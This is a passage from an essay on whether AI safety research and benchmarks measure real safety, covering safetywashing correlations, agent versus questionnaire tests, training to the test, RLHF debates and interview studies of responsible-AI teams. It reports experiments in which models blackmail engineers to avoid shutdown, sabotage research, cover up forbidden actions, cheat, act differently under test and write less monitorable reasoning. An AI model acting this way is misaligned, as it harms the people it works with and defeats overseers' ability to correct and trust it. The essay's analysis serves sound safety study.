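The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The models' order on capability therefore predicts their order on the safety test almost perfectly, which makes a better safety score weak evidence that anyone did useful safety work. But the correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the safety scores, or that the test is worthless. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so the five safety scores could run from 10% to 95% or from 61% to 65%. D ranks above E on safety despite being less capable, which may be the only sign of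 real safety work in the table.

Five models are also too few to support much of a conclusion. Of the 120 possible safety rankings, five would give a correlation of at least 0.9, so an unrelated ranking would reach that level about 4% of the time. Someone who checked 20 unrelated benchmarks on five models would have a better than even chance of finding at least one correlation that high. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and not completing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm. This looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

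Ren and colleagues had more models, and many of their correlations were strong. They express them as percentages, so 0.9 would be 90%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
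| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
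| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Pairs of their capabilities benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities and the computing power used in training.

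The negative figures matter at least as much. More capable models agreed with users more readily and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The WMDP result is partly due to the scoring, since every correct answer lowers the safety score, but the extra knowledge is real. A company that reported only the benchmarks at the top of the table could show steady progress while the risks measured by those at the bottom grew.

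Developers can be selective even within one benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias with two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text does not settle the answer, and a fair model should say so. In the other kind, the text contains the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capabilities at −37.3%, and scores on the others at 76.8%. BBQ includes the second kind as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, used it as a safety metric.

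The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. This score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Someone comparing these scores would think the second model was better calibrated, when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

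A high correlation can also be good news for users, who are better off if more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, whoever deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models grow. They object to companies presenting the improvement as a result of safety work, and they want researchers to spend their time on problems that growth won't fix. Their objection is sound when judging what a safety team contributed, because users would have had the benefit anyway, but it is weaker when judging whether this year's model is safer than last year's. They also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

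Ren and colleagues suggest some reasons for safetywashing: people treat work as safety research because a known safety researcher did it, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that funders like. These reasons fit the career incentives described earlier, but the paper does not measure how common they are. Its correlations show that companies could gain from safetywashing but provide little evidence of how many do it on purpose.

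### When safety scores disagree

Later studies support the warning about single scores but suggest that capability is only part of the problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) groups 56 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank models similarly. Among benchmarks that share the label refusal, safety detection or bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. These tests could still be well made, since a concept such as refusal may have several separate parts. For example, a model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still agree to write a threatening letter. If so, a company cannot use one refusal benchmark to measure refusal in general.

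Wang and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among tests for agents. They ran 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. Either company could therefore cite a real test result to claim that its model was the safest of the 18.

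AgentHarm's scoring may help explain the first case. A model gets a better safety score for completing less of a harmful task, whether it refuses or tries and fails. A less capable model can therefore look safe, and its score could get worse as it became more capable, even if it refused just as often.

The study also shows that whether a benchmark tracks capabilities can depend on how it is scored. On R-Judge, models' overall accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The share of harmless records they recognised, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16.

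Some safety scores do correlate with each other. After allowing for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and another test of whether models comply with forbidden requests under jailbreaks. With 19 models, the plausible range is 0.17 to 0.97, so the link could be weak or very strong. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and a buyer worried about that risk could reasonably use either as a rough guide.

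### Situations that tests leave out

A company could pick its benchmarks honestly and still test the wrong thing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One such test tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Almost any current model can spot the right answer, but that answer may not predict what an agent would do with access to email, files and a bank account.

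Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the inference needs two assumptions. The model's answers must match its behaviour once it runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Its behaviour must also carry over from the situations tested to the others it will meet. They concentrate on the first assumption and see four reasons for doubt:

- A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few sentences. An agent may have to piece them together from chat messages, emails and documents about other things.
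- The questionnaire usually offers a short list of answers. An agent can build a harmful plan from many small steps that each look innocent.
- An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts, sometimes over hundreds of steps, whereas a questionnaire normally ends after one reply.
- The scaffold changes how the model reasons, for example by making it plan or by storing notes from earlier work.

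Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation, but agents built on the same models often carried them out. In another experiment, standard safety training on a misaligned model produced good behaviour in chat tests but not in tasks that required action. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't establish how large the gap between conversation and action usually is. The correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test gives some reason to think that conversations can help rank agents, even if they understate how often agents misbehave. However, the jailbreak test makes real requests rather than asking models to predict their own conduct, so the correlation doesn't support the use of questionnaires.

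MACHIAVELLI, one of the tests they criticise, did well by Ren and colleagues' standard because its scores did not rise with capabilities. A test that meets this standard can still have other faults.

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, can widen coverage because testers can follow their own ideas, but people use the term for very different activities. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found that exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, who tested it, with what resources, and what decisions followed. A reader therefore learns very little from a statement that a company red-teamed its model for a thousand hours. The testers could have been experts trying to get weapons advice from the finished product, or volunteers typing insults at an early version. Feffer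 and colleagues think red-teaming can be valuable, but warn that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

Published research has gaps in coverage too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them corporate and 795 academic, and sorted these into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and behaviours. For much of the analysis, they split credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received half a paper.

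Corporate research increasingly concentrated on pre-deployment work, mainly alignment and testing, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with the high-stakes subjects that Strauss and colleagues searched for, which included medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation and false statements by models. A study of how a chatbot handles questions about warfarin in long conversations would be part of that 4%.

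Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own product. That is plausible, but university researchers have no product to protect, and only 6% of their papers covered the same subjects. Lack of data probably explains much of the gap in their work, because companies hold the records of how people use their systems and outsiders rarely see them.

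The study also excluded system cards and could not count unpublished work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its models in production. It is good evidence of what outsiders can learn from published research, but weaker evidence of how safety teams spend their time.

### An experiment in training to the test

The clearest evidence on training to the test comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses tests that place the company's model, Claude, in a fictional dilemma where it can achieve its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

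Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of faults.

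Kutasov and colleagues then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on these matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the audits. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, neither of which targeted the blackmail test.

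Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like those in a safety test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate came close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence of the cause.

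These results come from one company's models, and the audits are themselves proxies, but the results still bear directly on careers. If Anthropic had promoted staff for lowering the blackmail rate, those who trained on dilemmas resembling the test would have reached about 1% and earned their promotions without falsifying anything. The researchers found the weakness because they also checked results they had not trained on, which can be done without suspecting anyone of bad faith.

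Training against a benchmark can produce improvements that carry over to other tests. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude work as an automated researcher, devising ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of smaller models. Claude could see its results on public benchmarks and keep trying until they improved, which is close to an ideal setting for Goodhart's law. Its best methods still worked on benchmarks it had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. It probably helped that Anthropic rejected methods that damaged general abilities and used a monitor to enforce its restrictions. A check of about 1,600 transcripts found cheating attempts in 39. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

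Scores can also be useful when models behave differently under test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore underestimated the real rate, but models that scored better still tended to behave better in production, so a manager could have used the scores to choose between two models.

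Experience with training at Anthropic has been less encouraging than the best of these experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is a research team's overall judgement, not a controlled comparison, but it came from the same company seven months after Kutasov and colleagues described their successes.

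Lindsey also describes a measure that can become less reliable without anyone training against it. Staff look for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If a company counted suspicious passages, the count could therefore fall from one model to the next just because the newer model wrote out less of its reasoning.

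## Safety research that does not change current products

If models write out less of their reasoning, safety teams will need another way to notice bad intentions, and finding one could take years. That research may not change any current product, and it is hard to tell early on whether it will make a later one safer.

Suppose a colleague of the warfarin researcher spends two years learning to detect dangerous medical advice from a model's internal calculations. The chatbot stays the same throughout. Her work could end in any of these ways, or in a mixture of them:

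| What happens next | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Engineers build her detector into a model released three years later | Positive, unless they would have had an equally good detector anyway |
| A health regulator reads her paper and restricts chatbots in pharmacies | Positive if the restriction prevents more harm than it causes, even if her employer does nothing |
| Engineers use her findings mainly to help the model remember long conversations, and it sells better | Positive only if the reduction in harm outweighs the risk from a more capable model |
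| Nobody uses the work | None, though a published failure may save others from repeating it |

After two years, she may have the same papers, talks and good performance review in all four cases. Her manager has little evidence beyond her own forecast of what the work will lead to.

### Forecasts that suit the forecaster

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that forecasts like hers let safety researchers justify whatever their surroundings reward. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism. The future could go in so many ways that researchers can nearly always imagine a scenario in which the project they want to do helps. Ngo thinks that money, prestige and closeness to power influenced which scenarios people believed, and that colleagues were too polite to challenge those beliefs. He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization".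 In his view, researchers who meant to advance safety faster than capabilities ended up doing much of the work that advanced capabilities.

One of Ngo's main examples is the "overhang" argument. If computing power keeps getting cheaper while nobody builds better models, capabilities could jump suddenly when somebody finally does, leaving little time to react. Faster progress now might therefore mean slower and safer progress later. Ngo accepts that this is possible in principle, but he says that people have used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input, nothing will be left to hold progress back.

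A reader of the essay replied that the overhang argument concerns the pace of progress at a given level of capability, not on a given date. If dangerous models arrive four years earlier, less computing power will be available, so the next advance may take longer. This defence is coherent but very hard to check. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, defends much of the research that Ngo attacks, but agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

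Researchers also get more reward for action than for restraint. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit says his research group in Prague saw several easy ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, including giving them space to work through problems. The group wrote nothing about them and turned to other research. It got almost no credit for this, and for some time it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Keeping a risky idea quiet also leaves a researcher without the CV entry they would get by publishing it with a safety argument attached.

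*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary causes explain most of the cases Ngo calls pessimization. This is a fair warning against treating every bad outcome as self-deception. Whether Ngo is right about AI depends on what happened in cases such as training from human feedback, which he and his critics argue about most.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. In the earliest work, in 2017, researchers used the method to teach software agents simple behaviours in toy environments. For several years the method changed no product that the public used. OpenAI then applied it to InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions,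 and to ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends this research, which he helped to start and later led at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to train it towards actions that people approved of. He expected problems with this approach, because people cannot always judge an action's consequences and a model might behave well only until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to study remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. These remedies also required training models with expensive human judgements, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical.

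Getting the basic method to work would show which problems it left unsolved. Researchers could test their predictions on real models instead of arguing about them, and they would learn how to turn theory into working systems. Christiano also thinks it is hard to persuade others to work on a speculative failure of a method that nobody has built.

He then answers the main objections:

- *It made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress.* Christiano replies that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and he uses the overhang argument.
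- *It hides problems that deserve a deeper solution.* Researchers can still train models without it to study those problems. Without RLHF, he expects that companies would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.
- *It is less safe than imitation.* He thinks this is probably false for models of equal usefulness, though he is uncertain. If the method does carry special risks, understanding them is a better protection than hoping that nobody thinks of using it.
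- *The whole approach cannot work for very advanced AI.* He accepts that this would be a powerful objection if it were true, because most of the benefits would disappear. He does not think anyone has shown it.

Paul Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He adds that improving RLHF counts as alignment research only if there is an argument that it addresses an important failure.

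Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where Christiano published the post, strongly disagreed. He argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more weight to the free, easy-to-use chat interface and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He also thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good on its own.

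Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their language suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that range, and guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought each of these dollars would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, which would mean a speedup of three to ten weeks. All of these figures are guesses, and none includes the benefits to safety.

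The evidence on how much RLHF mattered is mixed. Ngo points to OpenAI's report that its human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please raters, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain. He also cites Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and which he says had no RLHF, but in the earlier exchange that claim rested on an outsider's guess. Christiano had seen comparisons of two GPT-3 models, one with RLHF and one without, that showed real but modest differences, though the models may also have differed in other ways.

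RLHF probably helped turn chatbots into products. How much later this would have happened without safety researchers is less clear. If others would soon have developed the method, Christiano deserves less blame for the acceleration, but also less credit for the safety benefits. He is right that doing something sooner can still matter a great deal, but this is true of the harm as well as the benefits. Ngo also observes that safety researchers led similar projects at DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the people who would have developed the method anyway were themselves safety researchers who excused their work on the grounds that others would do it.

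The case is weaker evidence for Ngo's claim about motives. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full time, so the company's rewards cannot explain why he first believed in it. WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that could search the internet, fits the criticism better. Ngo remembers Schulman saying it was alignment work because models that could look things up would be more honest. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls arguing at the time that this was obviously not a good reason.

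Ngo says he cannot reliably tell whether speeding up AI was bad overall. Marks thinks the criticism depends on that question. He argues that today's models could do great damage but mostly don't, and that safety research deserves some of the credit. Ngo thinks most of the good outcomes were luck. He proposes treating arguments about hard-to-check alternatives as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising an employer. This would stop some bad excuses, but also rule out honest work whose benefits are hard to measure, including most long-term research.

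### Easy problems and hidden problems

A field can drift towards less useful work even if nobody makes excuses. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and changes fields. Bob picks an easier problem, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his enthusiasm and his funding.

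A field can change quickly when researchers working on hard problems give up more often than those working on easy ones. Suppose 100 researchers start out evenly divided between hard and easy problems, and each year 60% of those on hard problems give up, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about three people are left on hard problems and 26 on easy ones. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining researchers then work on easy problems, even though no one has switched to an easier problem to get promoted.

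Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. An executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will hear from several safety thinkers and adopt the view most compatible with doing so. He argues that individual researchers also "flinch away" from a problem when they see no way to start, and find reasons to do something easier. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he believes can find a way to start.

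He says he is assuming that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One later reviewer replied that much of what he criticises is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on, and thought that most of the post expressed a difference in taste. He and the reviewer could both be partly right, because Bob's results show that his problem is tractable but are little evidence of whether solving it would make a future system safer.

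Wei Dai worries in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that even successful safety research can do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and assumes they are unlikely to release a system while such a problem remains unsolved. If so, solving a legible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on problems they cannot see.

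Suppose a company's leaders will release a model as soon as they have fixed a visible fault, which will take 18 months. Fixing a hidden fault will take 15 months, so both fixes will be ready before the release. If extra staff cut the work on the visible fault to nine months, the company will release the model six months before anyone has fixed the hidden one.

Dai's argument is weakest where it assumes that leaders would hold back a model while its faults were visible. One commenter noted that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release a model anyway, fixing its visible faults prevents harm without bringing the release forward. Dai is also mainly concerned with threats to humanity's survival, but for a patient on warfarin, a faster fix is better unless the earlier release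 exposes people to something worse.

Dai concludes that the most valuable work is often to make hidden problems visible. A paper that does this could be effective even if no engineer used it, because it could change what a board or a government is willing to allow. In his follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he gives the example of people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and admits that it is hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all such problems clear to the people who matter.

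### Whether safety teams mainly reassure the public

Research can also affect people's confidence in a company long before it affects any product. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that looking serious about safety helps leading AI companies recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers. Ellen also thinks that safety techniques help companies sell their models, and that people have less reason to restrict a company they believe is safe.

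In the warfarin example, the filter cut dangerous answers from 900 to 500 a month among 10,000 users. Reports of the company's careful safety work would have to attract another 8,000 similar users to bring the total back to 900. That total would overstate the harm if the new users had previously been getting worse advice elsewhere. But reassurance that led a government to drop a useful rule could do much more harm.

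Ellen criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for advertising jobs at these companies. It replied that working there can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people refused the jobs, less committed people would take them and the companies would still use the work for publicity. The claim that less committed people would take the jobs is plausible for a single vacancy, but less convincing if many qualified people refuse, since the company would then find it harder to look responsible.

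In a separate online discussion, one participant claimed that safety teams at most AI companies mainly exist to make the public less afraid and to reduce disobedience that makes models less useful. Another participant called this very false at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false at OpenAI, but did not know enough to judge other companies. The second participant added that much depends on whether a team finds ways to improve safety that the company won't resist, or simply follows its incentives, and said that companies have an obvious commercial reason to stop their models from helping bioterrorists.

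An attack that investigators traced to a chatbot could ruin the company that made it, so AI companies have a real motive to prevent such attacks. Preventing them both reassures people and protects them. The incentive is much weaker for harms that nobody notices or can trace, such as slightly worse medical decisions spread over millions of conversations.

The first participant then conceded that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be somewhat better, but maintained that their employers used them for reassurance. This is probably the most useful distinction in the dispute, because a team's purpose can differ from the company's use of it. In the comments on Ngo's essay, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 said that the company guided researchers who faced questions about extinction risk to dismiss it as science fiction and mention that a team of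 experts was making the technology safe. According to the commenter, the resistance to franker answers came mostly from middle managers, and changing the policy took months of internal argument.

### A team that tested its own method

Safety teams can best answer the accusation that their research is for show by testing whether it is useful and publishing the results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, did this in March 2025 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept, such as deception or a request for something harmful. Several companies had put a lot of work into the method.

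The team chose the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. It compared detectors built from the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

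The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and move on to other approaches. It did not call the method useless, and the features had helped it find misleading patterns in its own data. The result covers mainly one task, and a method that loses to a simple probe there might still find problems that nobody knows to look for. But the team could not have learned of this weakness from more papers on the features themselves.

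Marks argues that practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real. Ngo replies that asking only whether a method works teaches researchers very little, and that important discoveries often come from studying things that look useless. The two arguments apply to different stages of research. A team can study features for a while out of curiosity, but once it claims that the features will help detect dangerous behaviour, it can test that claim.

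### What a long project can show early

The team behind a long-term project can't yet show that it has prevented harm, but they can explain how it is supposed to. For the hypothetical detector, researchers might first show that it works on small models, then on the company's best model, and the safeguards team might then use it to block dangerous answers. The team behind a project meant to influence governments would instead name a decision and explain what evidence might change it. If the plan depends on a more capable product, the project's managers should also estimate the added risk.

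Tests along the way are useful only if a bad project would probably fail them. Suppose the manager thinks at the start that the detector has a 20% chance of ever being useful. After six months the researcher compares it with a linear probe on unfamiliar conversations. A project that will eventually succeed has an 80% chance of passing this test, and one that won't has a 30% chance. If it passes, the chance that the project will be useful rises to 40%:

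(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

If the project fails the test, the chance that it is useful falls to about 7%. But with an easier test, one that 75% of useless projects would pass, a pass would raise the chance only from 20% to 21%, so the researcher could report a success and her manager would learn almost nothing from it.

RLHF shows why a team should also decide in advance what would make it stop. Christiano planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a first prototype of one of the more advanced methods by the end of that year. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Missing those dates was not in itself a reason to give up, since new research often takes longer than people expect. A better plan would have been to reconsider if RLHF was improving products while work on the harder problem had stalled. Ngo says that, to a first approximation,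 the next step never came. Christiano thinks the work did help people study harder problems. If a condition had been agreed in advance, the two would at least have had something specific to check.

Ngo asks people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when those beliefs prove wrong or their reasons change. This would make it harder to switch justifications whenever a project disappoints. It would also protect honest researchers, because a team that stops a project at an agreed point has done what it promised. Managers would need to reward such teams in performance reviews, or researchers would choose stopping conditions that could never be met.

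Some basic research has no practical use that anyone can foresee. A company can still have good reasons to fund it, and the researchers can show progress by making correct predictions about models. But until someone finds a use for the results, the company should not cite that research as evidence that its current products are safe.

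## Why safety findings often fail to change products

Even a finding about a current product doesn't change that product by itself. In the warfarin example, the researcher could test the chatbot without anyone's permission, but only the managers in charge of the launch could require a filter. At many technology companies, that decision belongs to a product manager who has other goals and doesn't report to the safety team.

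Most of the evidence on what becomes of safety findings comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who look for problems such as bias, privacy violations and toxic answers in their company's AI products.

### Measuring a harm and fixing it

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. Half the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve other businesses. They included engineers, product managers, and researchers who had contact with products, but not legal or policy staff.

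The study treated the spread of ethics practices and their effect on products as separate questions. A practice is institutionalised when it becomes a standard part of how a company works, such as a review that every product must pass. A company can institutionalise many practices without improving its products, which is called means–ends decoupling.

Some of the companies had release procedures with several checkpoints and named individuals who approved each stage. Their product teams had to write risk assessments, which senior leaders apparently read closely enough to question data that might have been cherry-picked. Their staff had also built shared tools, such as filters for harmful content, that any product team could use.

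The effects on products were much less certain. Interviewees could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but many knew little about how product teams then made decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that staff had much more control over measuring problems than over mitigating them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's goals, whereas fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature that customers want.

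One applied scientist joined a high-priority launch three months before release. The scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had clear ethics guidelines and formal release procedures. This is only one person's account of one launch, but it shows that a company can require a review even when managers have already made their decision.

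The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it agreed to more cautious settings in other parts of the system.

Product teams also preferred quick fixes. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke some of its other systems. The applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose such fixes nine times out of ten without responsible-AI staff involved.

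Several people who worked on generative AI said their companies had known before release about faults that later made the news. In some cases, the product team's goals had taken priority. In others, staff had discussed how much risk was acceptable and wanted to see how people used the product. One interviewee supported marketing a new system as experimental, since users would then expect mistakes. So managers who release a product with a known fault may have considered the safety team's finding and reasonably decided that the benefits outweighed the risk.

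Many interviewees also thought it was their job to provide information and the product manager's job to decide. There is a good argument for this, because a product manager has to consider cost and usefulness as well as harm. This division of responsibility works less well when the harm falls on people the manager has little reason to think about.

The interview script included a question about how often the team's input led to a meaningful product change, but the paper gives no figure. The paper is good evidence that findings can fail to change products, but it doesn't show what share of them fail.

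### Why a willing product team may still do nothing

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Four interviewees worked in machine learning but did not focus on responsible AI. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

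Staff generally reported that people on product teams said they cared about ethics and were happy to help, but then often changed nothing. The interviews suggest several reasons, and the warfarin researcher might face the same obstacles if she worked at one of these companies.

A product manager might never have heard of the company's safety team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team there. Six people are far too few for an estimate, but they were people who needed to know about such a team.

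She would also have no authority to require a filter. Staff relied on persuasion, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. One director, who did not work on ethics, said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

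Launch dates can also be an obstacle, since a product manager's promotion may depend on shipping. Safety staff said in interviews that leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often consulted safety staff only after training the model, when changes were expensive. Safety staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the product team could still change direction without missing a deadline.

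Even a promise to add the filter might not last. Technology companies often reorganise their teams, which breaks up working relationships and makes it hard to learn what others have already tried. One intern's team had three bosses in three months. If the product manager who agreed to the filter moved to another project, the researcher would have to start again with the replacement.

Persisting could also damage her career. A man the study calls Dave had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to be the one who had to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they objected. Others said people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, partly because they were more likely to feel they had to speak up.

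Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not followed. That figure includes auditors who had seen even one recommendation ignored, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations companies rejected.

### How staff come to work on metrics

Many technology companies direct their work with a few headline numbers, often called North Star metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Each team has its own targets that contribute to these numbers. Dave was once told that getting the chief executive to adopt a headline metric for ethics or fairness would change everything. Without such a metric, responsible-AI staff felt pressure to produce numbers of their own.

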